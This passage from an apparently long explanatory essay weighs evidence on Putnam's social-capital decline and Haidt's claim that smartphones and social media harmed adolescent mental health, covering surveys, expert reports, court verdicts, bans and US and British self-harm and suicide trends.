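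Comparisons with Europe also weaken the case for television as an explanation. Stolle and Hooghe found that voting, party membership and trust in politicians had fallen in many European countries, but membership of non-political groups and trust in other people generally had not. Putnam reached a similar conclusion in 2002, after editing a collection of studies of several rich countries. Europeans had bought televisions too, so for television to explain the American decline, its effect must have been stronger in the United States or delayed elsewhere. A delay is possible, since younger Dutch people were already participating less, but most European records were too short to show one.

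### Is social capital too loose an idea to test?

The sociologist Alejandro Portes and the economist Steven Durlauf object that researchers define social capital partly by its effects. In his 1999 lecture, for instance, Putnam defined it as the norms and networks that "enhance people's ability to collaborate". If two towns had ten clubs each but only one town managed to repair its school, a researcher using this definition could count only that town's clubs as social capital. The claim that social capital helps towns repair schools would then be true whatever happened.

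In a related complaint, which Levine describes in *Bowling Alone after (almost) 20 years*, the political theorist Jean Cohen objected to Putnam's combining membership, trust, voting and other measures into a single index. She valued groups in which people discuss politics, but saw no particular virtue in trusting the government. By Levine's account, Putnam also adjusts the index until it best predicts good social outcomes, so its success at predicting them is weak evidence that social capital causes them. A fairer test would choose the index using data from some places and test it on others.

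Putnam can partly answer the charge of circularity. He accepted that close networks sometimes do harm, so he did not define social capital by good results alone. He also said he intended to study the consequences of its different forms. The objection does not affect his simplest evidence, because researchers can count club meetings without asking what the clubs achieved.

Putnam's estimate that Americans' total stock of social capital had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s is harder to defend. To reach a total, he would have to decide how many picnics are worth one club meeting, and how much trust is worth either. These weights would hardly matter if all the measures had fallen together, but Paxton found that trust fell while memberships held steady. Costa and Kahn avoided the problem by studying each activity separately and treating trust as a possible result of participation.

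### The missing confidants

*Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) seemed to show a large decline in close relationships. It compared answers to a question that the General Social Survey asked in 1985 and again in 2004. Interviewers asked people to name everyone with whom they had discussed "important matters" in the past six months. The average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the most common number fell from three to zero. The share of people who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%.

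This looked like unusually good evidence because the wording was identical and both samples were national, with about 1,500 people each. But McPherson and colleagues warned that they might have overestimated the number of isolated people. In 2008 they corrected a coding error that affected 41 responses, and their conclusions stayed much the same.

The sociologist Claude Fischer (2009) argued that the change was probably not real. Other surveys showed no comparable loss of social ties over the same years, and the 2004 data contained odd results, such as the share of people with postgraduate degrees who had no confidants, which reportedly rose from 1% to 16%. He suggested that the preceding part of the 2004 interview might have tired people out, or that a random technical error might have occurred. McPherson and colleagues defended their finding and criticised him for not weighting the data.

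Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin then looked at who had conducted the interviews. Their abstract, which Lewis (2013) reprinted in *Buddy system*, reports that some interviewers in 2004 recorded improbably high numbers of people with no confidants. Each name a respondent gave led to further questions about that person's age, education and relationship to the respondent, and about how well the people named knew one another. An interview with no names was therefore much shorter, which gave interviewers a reason to move on quickly. In the 2010 survey, interviewer effects were larger in versions of the questionnaire where interviewers were more likely to have become tired or learned to take shortcuts.

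Lee and Bearman proposed another explanation in 2017. The 2004 survey took place in a presidential election year, and the number of confidants people named fell sharply around the first televised debate. They argue that because politics was on people's minds, many took "important matters" to mean political matters. A woman who told her sister everything about her marriage but never discussed the election might then name nobody. Researchers still disagree about how much of the drop came from interviewers and how much from politics, but either explanation removes most of the reason to believe that isolation rose suddenly.

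The mistake was easier to make because the 2006 comparison had only two main surveys, and one of them was from a bad year. In the DDB data, a bad year would stand out from the surveys before and after it. Asking the same question in, say, 1995 would not have fixed the 2004 interviews, but it would have shown whether networks had already been shrinking.

### Evidence from after 2000

Longer records have strengthened parts of each side's case. An analysis of national surveys from 1972 to 2012, published by LSE (2015), found no general decline across socialising, group participation and trust. This finding and Putnam's own mixed verdicts in 2020 support Paxton's view that the components of social capital need separate explanations.

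The evidence on religion has come to favor Putnam. Ladd argued in the 1990s that new evangelical churches were gaining more members than older denominations were losing. But the Social Capital Project found that religious membership and attendance had both fallen since the early 1970s, when nearly seven in ten adults belonged to a church or synagogue. The membership figure covers any congregation, so people switching denominations cannot explain its fall.

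## The case that smartphones harmed a generation

In *End the Phone-Based Childhood Now*, Haidt gives declining social capital a small part in his thesis. He argues that from the late 1970s many American parents became afraid to leave their children unsupervised, partly because cable television covered missing children round the clock and partly because people knew and trusted their neighbours less. By the 1990s parents were keeping children indoors or sending them to activities run by adults. Then, in the early 2010s, teenagers swapped basic phones for smartphones and moved much of their social life online. The share of American teenagers with a smartphone rose from 23% in 2011 to 73% in 2015.

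In his lecture slides, *The Mass Destruction of Human Potential* (2025), Haidt describes these changes as two acts of a "Great Rewiring of Childhood". He thinks the second act set off the rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm among people born from 1996 onwards. The psychologist Jean Twenge puts less weight on lost play. In her testimony to the US Senate, *The impact of smartphones, social media, and school laptops on youth* (2026), she describes a "triple hit" of more screen time, less in-person time with friends and less sleep.

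Twenge attributes "a substantial amount" of the change to electronic devices, and Haidt and Rausch call social media a "substantial contributor". Putnam at least estimated television's contribution as a percentage. Because "substantial" doesn't specify a size, it is hard to say how small an effect would count against the thesis.

### Free play, phones and social media

The thesis combines claims about free play, phones and social media, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

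The loss of free play can't explain a sudden rise in depression by itself, because it was gradual and began decades earlier. By Haidt's own account, the generation before Gen Z had better mental health than their elders, though many of them grew up as parents were pulling children indoors. He argues instead that children who had lost their independence were more easily drawn into life online. If losing independence also made them more vulnerable to harm online, phones should have done less damage where children still roam. Haidt would also need to show that children outside the United States lost their freedom, because he rejects purely American explanations for an international trend and his own account of fearful parents is mostly American.

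The claim about phones concerns constant internet access, which includes games, pornography and notifications as well as social media. Haidt has seen no evidence that basic phones harmed the teenagers who used them to arrange to meet, so the natural test is to give some children basic phones or to keep smartphones out of schools. The claim about social media covers only certain platforms, but on any device. Researchers can test it by asking people to give up their accounts. A trial in which students quit Instagram but keep their phones would not measure the harm from other uses, such as playing online games late into the night.

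### How the harm would work

In *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt proposes four "foundational harms", the first of which is social deprivation. Teenagers spend about 50 hours a week on screens for leisure, which leaves less time for other activities. Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about two hours a day with friends outside school before 2010, and 67 minutes by 2019. Haidt considers online contact a poor substitute because it lacks body language, replies often come late, and a post may have a large audience ready to judge it. Phones can also spoil the time that friends do spend together, since many people will interrupt a conversation when their phone vibrates.

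The second is lost sleep. Teenagers scroll in bed, fall asleep later and feel worse. The third is fragmented attention. Haidt cites a study in which the typical adolescent received 237 notifications a day, about 15 per waking hour. Fragmented attention seems a better explanation for poor schoolwork than for depression.

The fourth harm is compulsive use. Haidt argues that likes and new videos repeatedly activate the brain's reward system, which adapts, so teenagers become anxious and irritable without their phones. He estimates that 5–15% of adolescents have this kind of problem.

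Haidt adds several reasons why social media would harm girls more than boys. Girls compare their appearance with other people's more often, and Instagram shows them many flattering photographs. When girls are aggressive, they more often exclude others or damage their reputations, which is easy to do online. They also share emotions and symptoms of mental disorders more readily, and face more sexual harassment.

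In *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*, Capraro, Globig and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to assess 26 claims from the book. For each claim, the panel revised a statement about the evidence over several rounds until nearly everyone could accept it.

| Mechanism | Does heavy use cause it? | Does it harm mental health? |
|---|---|---|
| Less time with friends | Strength and even direction probably depend on the person | Yes, if the deprivation is chronic |
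| Lost sleep | Can cause some sleep problems, but how much sleep people lose is unclear | Yes, if the deprivation is chronic |
| Fragmented attention | Some evidence of a link, too weak to confirm a cause | Preliminary evidence |
| Compulsive use | Preliminary correlations | A link, but the direction is unclear |
| Social comparison among girls | A link with body dissatisfaction, but the role of comparison is uncertain | No separate statement |

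Sleep is the only mechanism for which the panel accepted causal evidence at both steps. The evidence that phones reduce time with friends is weaker, partly because screen time may have replaced television or idle time instead.

The table probably understates how far the researchers agreed with Haidt, because a few objections were enough to soften a statement. In the first survey, most respondents thought 23 of the 26 claims were "probably true". But Haidt and Rausch co-wrote the paper, and there was some sign that critics were more likely to drop out. A later version has the more modest title *A collective review on some potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media use*.

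### Why puberty might matter

Haidt thinks these harms are worse during puberty, when the brain keeps the connections it uses often and loses many of the others. A girl who spends those years being judged online might develop a lasting tendency to see threats everywhere. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Gen Z's brains are 'growing around their phones'*, reports that Haidt compares a brain developing around a phone to a tree that warps around a tombstone.

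One of Haidt's examples of a sensitive period comes from Japanese children who lived in California in the 1970s. They came to feel American only if they attended school there for a few years between the ages of 9 and 15. This is evidence about cultural identity, but it doesn't show that social media permanently changes mood.

Haidt and Rausch cite more direct evidence from a 2022 study by Orben and colleagues, which found that the link between social media use and poor mental health was strongest at ages 11–13 for girls and 14–15 for boys, who reach puberty later. Twenge adds that depression, self-harm and suicide have risen more since 2010 among those aged 10 to 15 than among older teenagers. Both patterns fit the theory, but the first is a correlation that would also appear if unhappy children were especially likely to turn to social media at those ages.

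### From seven lines of evidence to a historical claim

Haidt and Rausch's *World Happiness Report* chapter presents seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony from young people, from the adults around them and from inside social media companies. The other four are academic studies, which Haidt and Rausch argue show that heavy users are more often depressed, that heavy use tends to come before depression, that people who cut down tend to improve, and that mental health worsened where fast broadband or Facebook arrived. The chapter covers only social media, so even if all seven lines held up, the claim about free play and much of the claim about phones would remain untested.

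They connect harm to individuals with the national trend by estimating how many young people were harmed. They estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media. If 10% use it compulsively, that is almost four million people. In a Pew Research Center survey, 45% of teenagers said social media reduced their sleep, which would be 17.5 million of the 39 million. They argue that the true effect could be larger because whole friendship groups moved online together and many users were going through puberty.

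One of the estimates is wrong. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to all 39 million and get 5.7 million victims, but 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million, and the rate is only for Instagram users aged 13 to 15. Even if every American that age used Instagram, the number of victims would be about 1.7 million, which is still appalling for a single week.

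More importantly, a count of people harmed today doesn't measure a change since 2010. Some victims of online bullying would have been bullied at school instead, and TikTok did not exist when the rise in depression began. Haidt and Rausch accept that their seven lines of evidence "do not prove" the historical claim. In After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), written for future juries, they replace the historical question with the "Population Harm Question" of whether the platforms are harming whole populations now. Their evidence suits that question better, but answering yes would not explain the earlier rise in depression.

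### What young people say

Teenagers gave mixed answers in the Pew survey. Among girls, 25% said social media hurt their mental health, 20% said it hurt their confidence and 50% said it hurt their sleep. Among boys, 14% said it hurt their mental health. About 10% of all teenagers said social media improved their mental health, and 74% said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch reply that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. Their reply is fair if the question is whether a product harms many of its users, but the benefits matter for its average effect, and therefore for national trends.

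Haidt and Rausch also worked with the Harris Poll to ask Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished nobody had invented. Half chose X, 47% TikTok, 43% Snapchat and 34% Instagram, but only 19% chose messaging apps and 15% YouTube. In a British survey of people aged 16 to 24, 62% thought social media did more harm than good to under-16s.

The regret is striking, but it doesn't fit the thesis that social media harms girls more than boys. Men were more likely than women to wish TikTok didn't exist (55% to 39%). X also drew more regret than Instagram, perhaps because people dislike its politics.

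The companies' own surveys predate Haidt's book, so they are harder to dismiss as a product of his publicity. One in three teenage girls told Meta that Instagram, which it owns, made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. In another Meta survey, of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Meta's researchers also noted that teenagers blamed Instagram, without prompting, for rising anxiety and depression.

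### What parents, teachers and clinicians say

In Pew's survey, 44% of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. The Harris Poll asked 1,013 American parents which products they wished had never been invented, with their own child in mind. TikTok and X were each named by 62%, the same share as guns, while only about a third named smartphones. Parents therefore seem to distinguish between the device and the platforms.

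Of 559 school principals, 42% firmly believed that smartphones and social media were major causes of worsening student mental health, and 1.3% thought the concern was overblown. In a teachers' union survey, 84% of educators said social media contributed to students' problems, but 92% blamed a lack of parental involvement. Meta surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 81% said social media made their patients' anxiety disorders worse, while 78% said the same of depression.

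Parents, teachers and clinicians can notice changes that a questionnaire misses. A mother may have seen her daughter stop sleeping well in the month the girl got a phone. But children usually get phones at about the age when sleep and mood change anyway, and clinicians mostly see the teenagers who are unwell. The accounts are also less independent than Haidt and Rausch suggest. Parents, teachers and teenagers talk to one another and read the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of surveys implies.

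Testimony is good evidence of direct harms such as blackmail, and a girl who was watching videos at 1 a.m. has a good idea why she is tired. But if she is also depressed, she can't tell whether she would have become depressed without her phone, and she is even less able to tell why depression rose across the country.

### What company documents show

The documents come from whistleblowers and lawsuits. A TikTok executive said that the product had compulsive use "baked into it". In 2022, staff at Snap, which runs Snapchat, knew of about 10,000 reports of sexual blackmail a month and thought most cases went unreported. In a chat, two Meta researchers wrote that Instagram "is a drug" and that "we're basically pushers". A Meta email described "total teen time spent" as the overall goal.

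The quotations are strong evidence of what the companies knew and wanted. That evidence mattered in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young plaintiff and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety. The quotations vary in how well they support the claim that social media causes depression. Chat messages record employees' opinions, and lawyers chose the most damaging ones. According to an internal TikTok report, compulsive use "correlates with" anxiety and memory problems, but confounding could explain the correlation. Internal experiments would be much better evidence, and Meta ran at least one, Project Mercury.

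### How much proof is enough?

Haidt and Rausch defend the civil-court standard of proof, the preponderance of the evidence, by comparing the consequences of each possible mistake. In their view, if governments wrongly conclude that social media is dangerous, children will wait until 16 for an account and find other ways to talk, whereas millions will suffer avoidable mental illness and abuse if governments wrongly conclude that it is safe.

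This argument supports a lower standard than the one they request. Courts use the preponderance standard because wrongly favouring either side is about equally bad, whereas Haidt and Rausch think failing to act against a real harm is far worse than restricting a harmless product. If it is nine times as bad, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. They accept something like this for parents. In After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, they recommend that parents follow the precautionary principle, which allows action even when harm is less likely than not.

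The conclusion depends on restrictions being effective and doing little harm themselves. Haidt grants that online contact especially benefits isolated young people, who might lose more than a few years of scrolling under restrictions. And an age limit that most teenagers evade would prevent little harm, however serious the danger. More than half of the researchers surveyed by Capraro and colleagues expected age limits, delayed smartphone use and phone-free schools to help, yet over 93% agreed that the evidence was too preliminary to establish whether these measures work.

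In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) note that scientific organisations examining social media have reached different conclusions and recommendations. Some may simply require different amounts of proof. An organisation can also recommend action without accepting the historical claim. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), the National Academies report that Zuckerberg cited to the Senate, did not accept that claim but still proposed steps to protect young people while research continued.

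## The case against the smartphone thesis

*Nature* ran a hostile review of *The Anxious Generation* within days of the book's publication. In *The great rewiring*, Odgers (2024) agreed that young people were in crisis and that social media platforms needed considerable reform. But she wrote that hundreds of researchers, including her, had looked for effects as large as those Haidt describes and found only small, mixed or no associations.

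Her main objection is that Haidt mistakes correlation for cause. Where studies do find a link over time, she thinks it reflects reverse causation. Depression can change how teenagers use the platforms as well as how much. A depressed girl might search for posts about self-harm while a classmate spends the same hour sharing jokes. If researchers then found that depressed girls see more disturbing posts, the result would be partly due to what the girls had searched for.

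Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes an April 2026 talk in which Odgers drew on her own research. Since 2008 she has followed thousands of 10–14-year-olds through their phones, school records and sleep data. Depressed girls used social media more, but social media use didn't seem to predict later depression. Haidt's side disputes this reading of the research, which After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* calls "reverse predictability".

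Smartphone use could lower mood while low mood also increases use. Longitudinal studies usually test whether use at one survey predicts a change in mood by the next, so they can miss harm that occurred before the first survey. If a year of late-night scrolling has already made a girl unhappy, she will be an unhappy heavy user at the first survey, and her mood may not get any worse by the second.

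Odgers also cites the largest long-term American study of adolescent brain development, which found no drastic changes associated with digital technology. This is a fair reply to Haidt's talk of "rewiring" but a weaker one to his claim about depression, since a teenager could become depressed from losing sleep without any change visible on a brain scan.

### Other causes and older worries

Odgers fears that blaming phones will distract people from the real causes of the crisis. In her talk she pointed to the adults around children. The number of parents dying from overdoses more than doubled in the decade to 2021, and caregivers' mental health is one of the best predictors of how children fare. Clark and Hetrick (2026), in *Banning social media is a distraction from the real crisis*, similarly argue that the focus on social media draws attention away from economic causes of distress.

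Overdose deaths rose at about the right time, but only a small minority of children lose a parent this way, and an American drug epidemic can't explain a rise in other countries. Caregivers' mental health could affect many more children, but it can explain a national trend only if it has worsened, just as moving house could explain the decline Putnam described only if it had become more common. Odgers's account would be easier to test if she said how much of the rise it should explain. If it is right, the increase should also be much smaller among teenagers whose parents are well.

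In a 2020 article, Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which worries about novels, radio and television gave way to worries about smartphones. Each time, the public and politicians ask psychologists whether the new technology harms children. The psychologists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, and the next one arrives before they have a useful answer. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski expect concern about social media to give way to concern about augmented reality and artificial intelligence.

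Orben's history is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that the earlier worries were mistaken. Researchers never settled how much television contributed to civic decline, and people stopped arguing about it mostly because they moved on to newer concerns.

### How much harm do the sceptics accept?

Haidt's critics disagree with one another about the size of the harm. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, thinks it is close to zero. In Platformer's *Inside the debate over The Anxious Generation*, he points out that the suicide rate among middle-aged white men is three to five times the rate among teenage girls. Rausch has rightly replied that a rise from a low rate still matters, since the girls' rate could have doubled while staying below the men's. A study that finds no clear effect supports Ferguson's position only if it is precise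 enough to rule out an effect worth worrying about.

Andrew Przybylski, who studies technology and behaviour at Oxford, makes the more cautious claim that Haidt hasn't proved his case. He told Platformer that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and that Haidt was "vote counting", or adding up studies without regard to their quality. Three large, careful studies can outweigh 19 poor ones. Przybylski's team had also run thousands of analyses on data behind some of Twenge's findings. On average, screen time was about as strongly correlated with wellbeing as wearing glasses was.

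The point about vote counting is sound. But whether Haidt's claim is extraordinary depends on what people expected beforehand. Teenagers changed how they spend several hours of every day, and some people would be more surprised if this had not affected teenagers' mood. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski suggest that expert bodies should state what evidence would change their conclusions, and it would help if individual sceptics did too.

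Other researchers think the effects are uneven. *Banning children's social media use* cites work by Patti Valkenburg and colleagues for the finding that the amount of social media use doesn't affect the wellbeing of the great majority of children. This finding doesn't rule out Haidt's thesis. Suppose social media has no effect on nine teenagers in ten but makes half of the remaining tenth depressed. The national rate of teenage depression could then rise by up to five percentage points, even though the average effect looked small.

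Some critics mainly object to the remedy. *Will restricting the age of access to social media reduce mental illness*, an article about Australian youth, accepts that there is converging evidence of a possible causal link. But some of the harm might come from parents' own use, which an age limit for children wouldn't change. Stewart (2026), in *Social media bans fail Black youth as a long-term solution*, accepts that the risks are real but wants governments to regulate the platforms instead of cutting off access. Someone could hold this view and still agree with all of Haidt's account of the 2010s.

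It is hard to tell how many experts hold each position. Arslan (2025), in *Consensus*, notes that Orben, Przybylski and the psychologist Lucy Foulkes seem to have stayed out of or left the large expert panel on Haidt's claims. He writes that in at least two cases, this was because the researchers didn't trust the process.

### Three expert reports with four sources in common

Official bodies disagree as well. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared advice from the US Surgeon General, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Academies.

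| Body | Length | Journal articles cited | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General | 25 pages | 64 | Too little evidence that social media is safe enough for children; limit their access further |
| APA (two advisories) | 6 and 11 pages | 77 | Social media is not inherently good or bad for young people; change its design |
| National Academies | 287 pages | 527 | The research does not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population; be wary of measures aimed at everyone |

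The three reports cited 617 different journal articles in total. Only four, or less than 1%, appeared in all three, and another 20 appeared in two. The percentage makes the problem look worse than it is, because the Surgeon General cited only 64 articles, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 10%. But four is still very few, especially when one list has more than 500 entries.

The three bodies at least chose similar kinds of research. Of the 355 articles mainly about the effects of social media, about 17% used a method that could plausibly support a causal claim. The Surgeon General's report had the highest share, at 31%, though the differences between the reports were not statistically significant. So the most worried body did not simply have the weakest studies.

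Because there is so little causal evidence, conclusions depend heavily on which question is asked. The Surgeon General asked whether research had shown social media to be safe, the National Academies asked whether research had shown it to be changing the health of a population, and both could correctly answer no. In effect, they disagree about whether social media is more like a new medicine, which a company has to test before selling, or a new board game, which it can sell without a trial.

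The APA and the Surgeon General also cited research carelessly. The APA claimed that endless scrolling is particularly risky for young people, but the study it cited was about self-control among Mexican-American teenagers and contained no conclusions about social media. The Surgeon General cited research as evidence that self-harm content can make self-harm seem normal, but left out the finding that users often supported one another and suggested treatment. About a fifth of the APA's journal citations were to work by members of its own advisory panel.

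Przybylski is a party to this dispute, and the report rated highest in the comparison was the one closest to his own view. Judging how fairly a report handles evidence also takes some interpretation, and one researcher did most of the judging. The findings about citation errors are more reliable, since anyone can check them against the studies.

### The article on bans and its authors' industry ties

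In 2026 Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers extended the demand for evidence to governments that ban young people from social media. Their article in Frontiers in Developmental Psychology, *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth*, reviews experiments in which people restricted their social media use, none of which included the young people whom the bans cover. It argues that bans are unlikely to change young people's use for the better, and recommends ways to evaluate them.

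Four Spanish specialists commented on it in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*. Josep Maria Suelves, a public health researcher, objected that it was not a systematic review and didn't properly explain how the authors had chosen the studies. The psychologist Natalia Martín-María noted that the experiments lasted about a month, which might be long enough for people to miss social media but too short for them to benefit from leaving it. José César Perales, another psychologist, also found the method weak but agreed with the conclusion.

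The lawyer Paloma Llaneza criticized the paper for rejecting trials as support for bans, because the participants were adults, and then citing the same trials' weak results as a reason to doubt bans. Her objection doesn't undermine the claim in the paper's title, since trials on adults provide little evidence about 13-year-olds in either direction. It does count against the press release's statement that 40% of the experiments found harmful effects or no effect. That figure relies on vote counting, combines two very different results, and suggests that most of the experiments found some benefit.

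Llaneza was more troubled by the authors' declared interests. Odgers sits on YouTube's Youth and Families Advisory Committee. Schueller advises Headspace and Lind has a stake in Ksana Health, both digital mental health companies. Odgers's tie matters most because some of the bans cover YouTube.

Such ties give readers a reason to check an argument, though they don't make it wrong. Checking is fairly easy if the authors have analysed public data. It is harder for a narrative review, because the authors may have influenced the result by their choice of studies, so Suelves's complaint and Llaneza's reinforce each other. The concern doesn't apply equally to all sceptics. A disclosure form from Orben lists mostly public and charitable payers, along with one paid lecture at Apple University in 2023. Haidt also has an interest, as the author of a bestseller on the subject.

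### What if a ban is the mistake?

Haidt argues that if governments act and he is wrong, the consequences will be "minimal and reversible". The sceptics deny both claims. Odgers, in *Why I Changed My Mind About Age-Gating and Social Media Bans*, points out that a platform can't exclude children without checking every user's age. The checks create new databases of sensitive information, which hackers can steal, and repealing the law would not retrieve a stolen passport scan. Clements (2026), in *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, adds that the data may go to companies that have already proved untrustworthy.

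Bans also affect young people who benefit from social media. Stewart writes that Black teenagers often rely on it for news and community support. *Social media ban for under-16s in Aotearoa* reports early Australian data in which a quarter of parents said their child had lost social connection or peer support, and about as many said their child had moved to less regulated platforms. Odgers thinks bans let the companies "off the hook". She would tax them to pay for school counsellors, drop-in centres and digital mental health services, though these would also need testing. The legal scholar Urs Gasser, in CORDIS's *Are social media bans the best solution*, would require companies to design their products for children, which he considers more demanding than a ban.

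These objections can change how much proof a government needs. Suppose an age limit reduces wellbeing by one unit whether or not social media is harmful, and would prevent ten units of harm if it is. The limit is worth having if the chance of harm is above 10%. But if so many teenagers evade it that it prevents only a fifth of the harm, the benefit falls to two units and the chance of harm has to be above 50%. This could happen. When South Korea blocked under-16s from online games late at night, they slept only a minute and a half longer, according to Platformer.

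A government can therefore grow more confident that social media is harmful and still lack a good case for a ban. After the UK announced a ban for under-16s in June 2026, BMJ Group's *The UK's social media ban is a gamble* described the evidence of population-level harm as growing but the evidence that bans work as still weak.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

Llaneza finds the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube more convincing than the research. She says the jury "convicted" them, but it was a civil case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health problems worse. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and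 recommended another $3 million as punishment. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay.

Good Morning America reports that jurors split ten to two on every question and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. California civil verdicts require only nine of twelve jurors to agree, and jurors apply the preponderance standard that Haidt and Rausch borrow. A "substantial factor" doesn't have to be the only or main cause.

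The verdict is therefore a finding that two companies' negligence probably contributed to one woman's illness. After Babel notes that the companies argued in their defence that there was no scientific evidence of harm to adolescent mental health. The jury could find against them on K.G.M.'s own history without deciding what social media does to the average teenager, and nobody asked it why depression rose across the country. Meta goes too far the other way in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) when it says teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app, because an app can be one of several causes of an illness.

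The New Mexico verdict a day earlier, which cost Meta $375 million, has even less to do with depression because it concerned the company's failure to protect young users from predators.

The K.G.M. case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. Companies have mostly settled since then. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that a second test case ended in July without a trial, and that all four defendants had settled a third by early November. Settlements are not admissions and set no precedent. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, particularly on causation, but don't trust juries to accept them.

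Even if every test case had gone to a verdict, the results would be a poor guide to the effects of social media. The plaintiffs are people who used the platforms and became ill, and a trial has no comparison group of people who used them just as much and stayed well. The pre-trial filings against the companies also relied on selective and sometimes outdated research, according to an analysis cited by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski.

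The largest settlement may eventually produce better evidence than the verdict did. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed in August to pay 47 states and to change Facebook and Instagram for children. It promised a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts. If Meta introduces these changes in some states before others, researchers will be able to compare those states; otherwise, they will only be able to compare the periods before and after the changes.

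## How far adolescent mental health fell, and where

Haidt and Odgers agree that young people are in crisis and disagree mostly about the cause, but the size of the decline is also uncertain. Some of the best-known figures could have risen even if no teenager had felt worse, because doctors began asking more questions and hospitals changed how they recorded injuries. Other figures are much harder to attribute to such changes. The decline was far from worldwide, and in the United States it has partly reversed since 2021.

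### The American figures

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys high school students every two years, asking whether they felt so sad or hopeless for at least two weeks that they stopped some of their usual activities. The share of girls who said yes rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, according to AllSides' *CDC reports 60% increases in high school girls seriously considering or planning* (2023).

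The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs a survey that comes closer to a diagnosis. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) defines a major depressive episode as at least two weeks of feeling depressed or losing interest in things for most of the day, nearly every day, along with problems such as poor sleep or thoughts of death. The chart site Voronoi reports that 8.1% of 12–17-year-olds had an episode in 2009.

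By 2019 the rate was 15.7%. SAMHSA then changed its methods, and CBS News notes that the agency cautions against directly comparing newer results with those from before 2021. Voronoi makes such a comparison when it describes the 2023 rate as more than double the 2009 rate. The rate had almost doubled by 2019 under the old method, so the two series don't need to be combined to show a large increase.

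Records of hospital visits and deaths depend less than surveys do on how teenagers answer questions. Melissa Mercado and her colleagues at the CDC studied emergency visits for self-inflicted injuries up to 2015, and the National Center for Health Statistics counts suicides from death certificates.

| Measure | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sadness, high school students, 2011 to 2021 | 36% to 57% | 21% to 29% |
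| Major depressive episode in the past year, ages 12–17, 2007 to 2017 | 12% to 20% | 5% to 7% |
| Emergency visits for self-harm, ages 10–14, 2009 to 2015 | 110 to 318 per 100,000 | No clear change |
| Suicide, ages 15–19, 2007 to 2015 | 2.4 to 5.1 per 100,000 | 10.8 to 14.2 per 100,000 |

Girls fared worse on the first three measures. The girls' suicide rate more than doubled while the boys' rose by about a third, but the boys' increase was larger in deaths per 100,000. Among children aged 10 to 14, the suicide rate roughly tripled, from 0.9 per 100,000 in 2007 to 2.9 in 2018.

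The starting year also matters, as it did when Schudson complained that Putnam measured everyone against an unusually civic generation. The teenage suicide rate was near a low in 2007. In 1990 the rate at ages 15 to 19 had been 18.1 for boys and 3.7 for girls. In 2015 the boys' rate was still well below its earlier peak, but the girls' rate was above its earlier peak.

### How the numbers could rise without more illness

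In 2011 federal guidelines recommended yearly depression screening for adolescent girls, and insurers had to cover it. After that, a doctor might ask a 14-year-old girl about suicidal thoughts at a routine check-up and send her to hospital if she said she'd had some. A few years earlier nobody would have asked, and she would not have appeared in any hospital statistics.

In October 2015, hospitals also adopted new diagnostic codes that made them more likely to record whether an injury was self-inflicted. A year later, the rules for coding suicidal thoughts changed too. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie examined children's hospital visits in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019 and found that recorded suicide-related visits rose after the changes in screening and coding. They concluded that suicidal behaviour had probably increased much less than the number of recorded visits.

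This is good evidence that hospital billing records exaggerate the trend, at least in New Jersey, which has one of the country's lowest suicide rates. But that exaggeration doesn't explain the figures Mercado and her colleagues reported. Their series ends in 2015, so nearly all of the rise came before the new codes, and it relies on staff who read emergency department notes instead of billing codes. A coding change should also have raised the figures for boys. The screening guidelines singled out girls, so they could account for some of the difference between the sexes, but girls who arrive with cut wrists usually come because of the injury, not a screening questionnaire.

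In Britain, the rate of self-harm recorded by family doctors also rose, by 68% among girls aged 13 to 16 between 2011 and 2014. British doctors, too, may have become more alert to self-harm, but American insurance rules and billing codes cannot explain the British increase.

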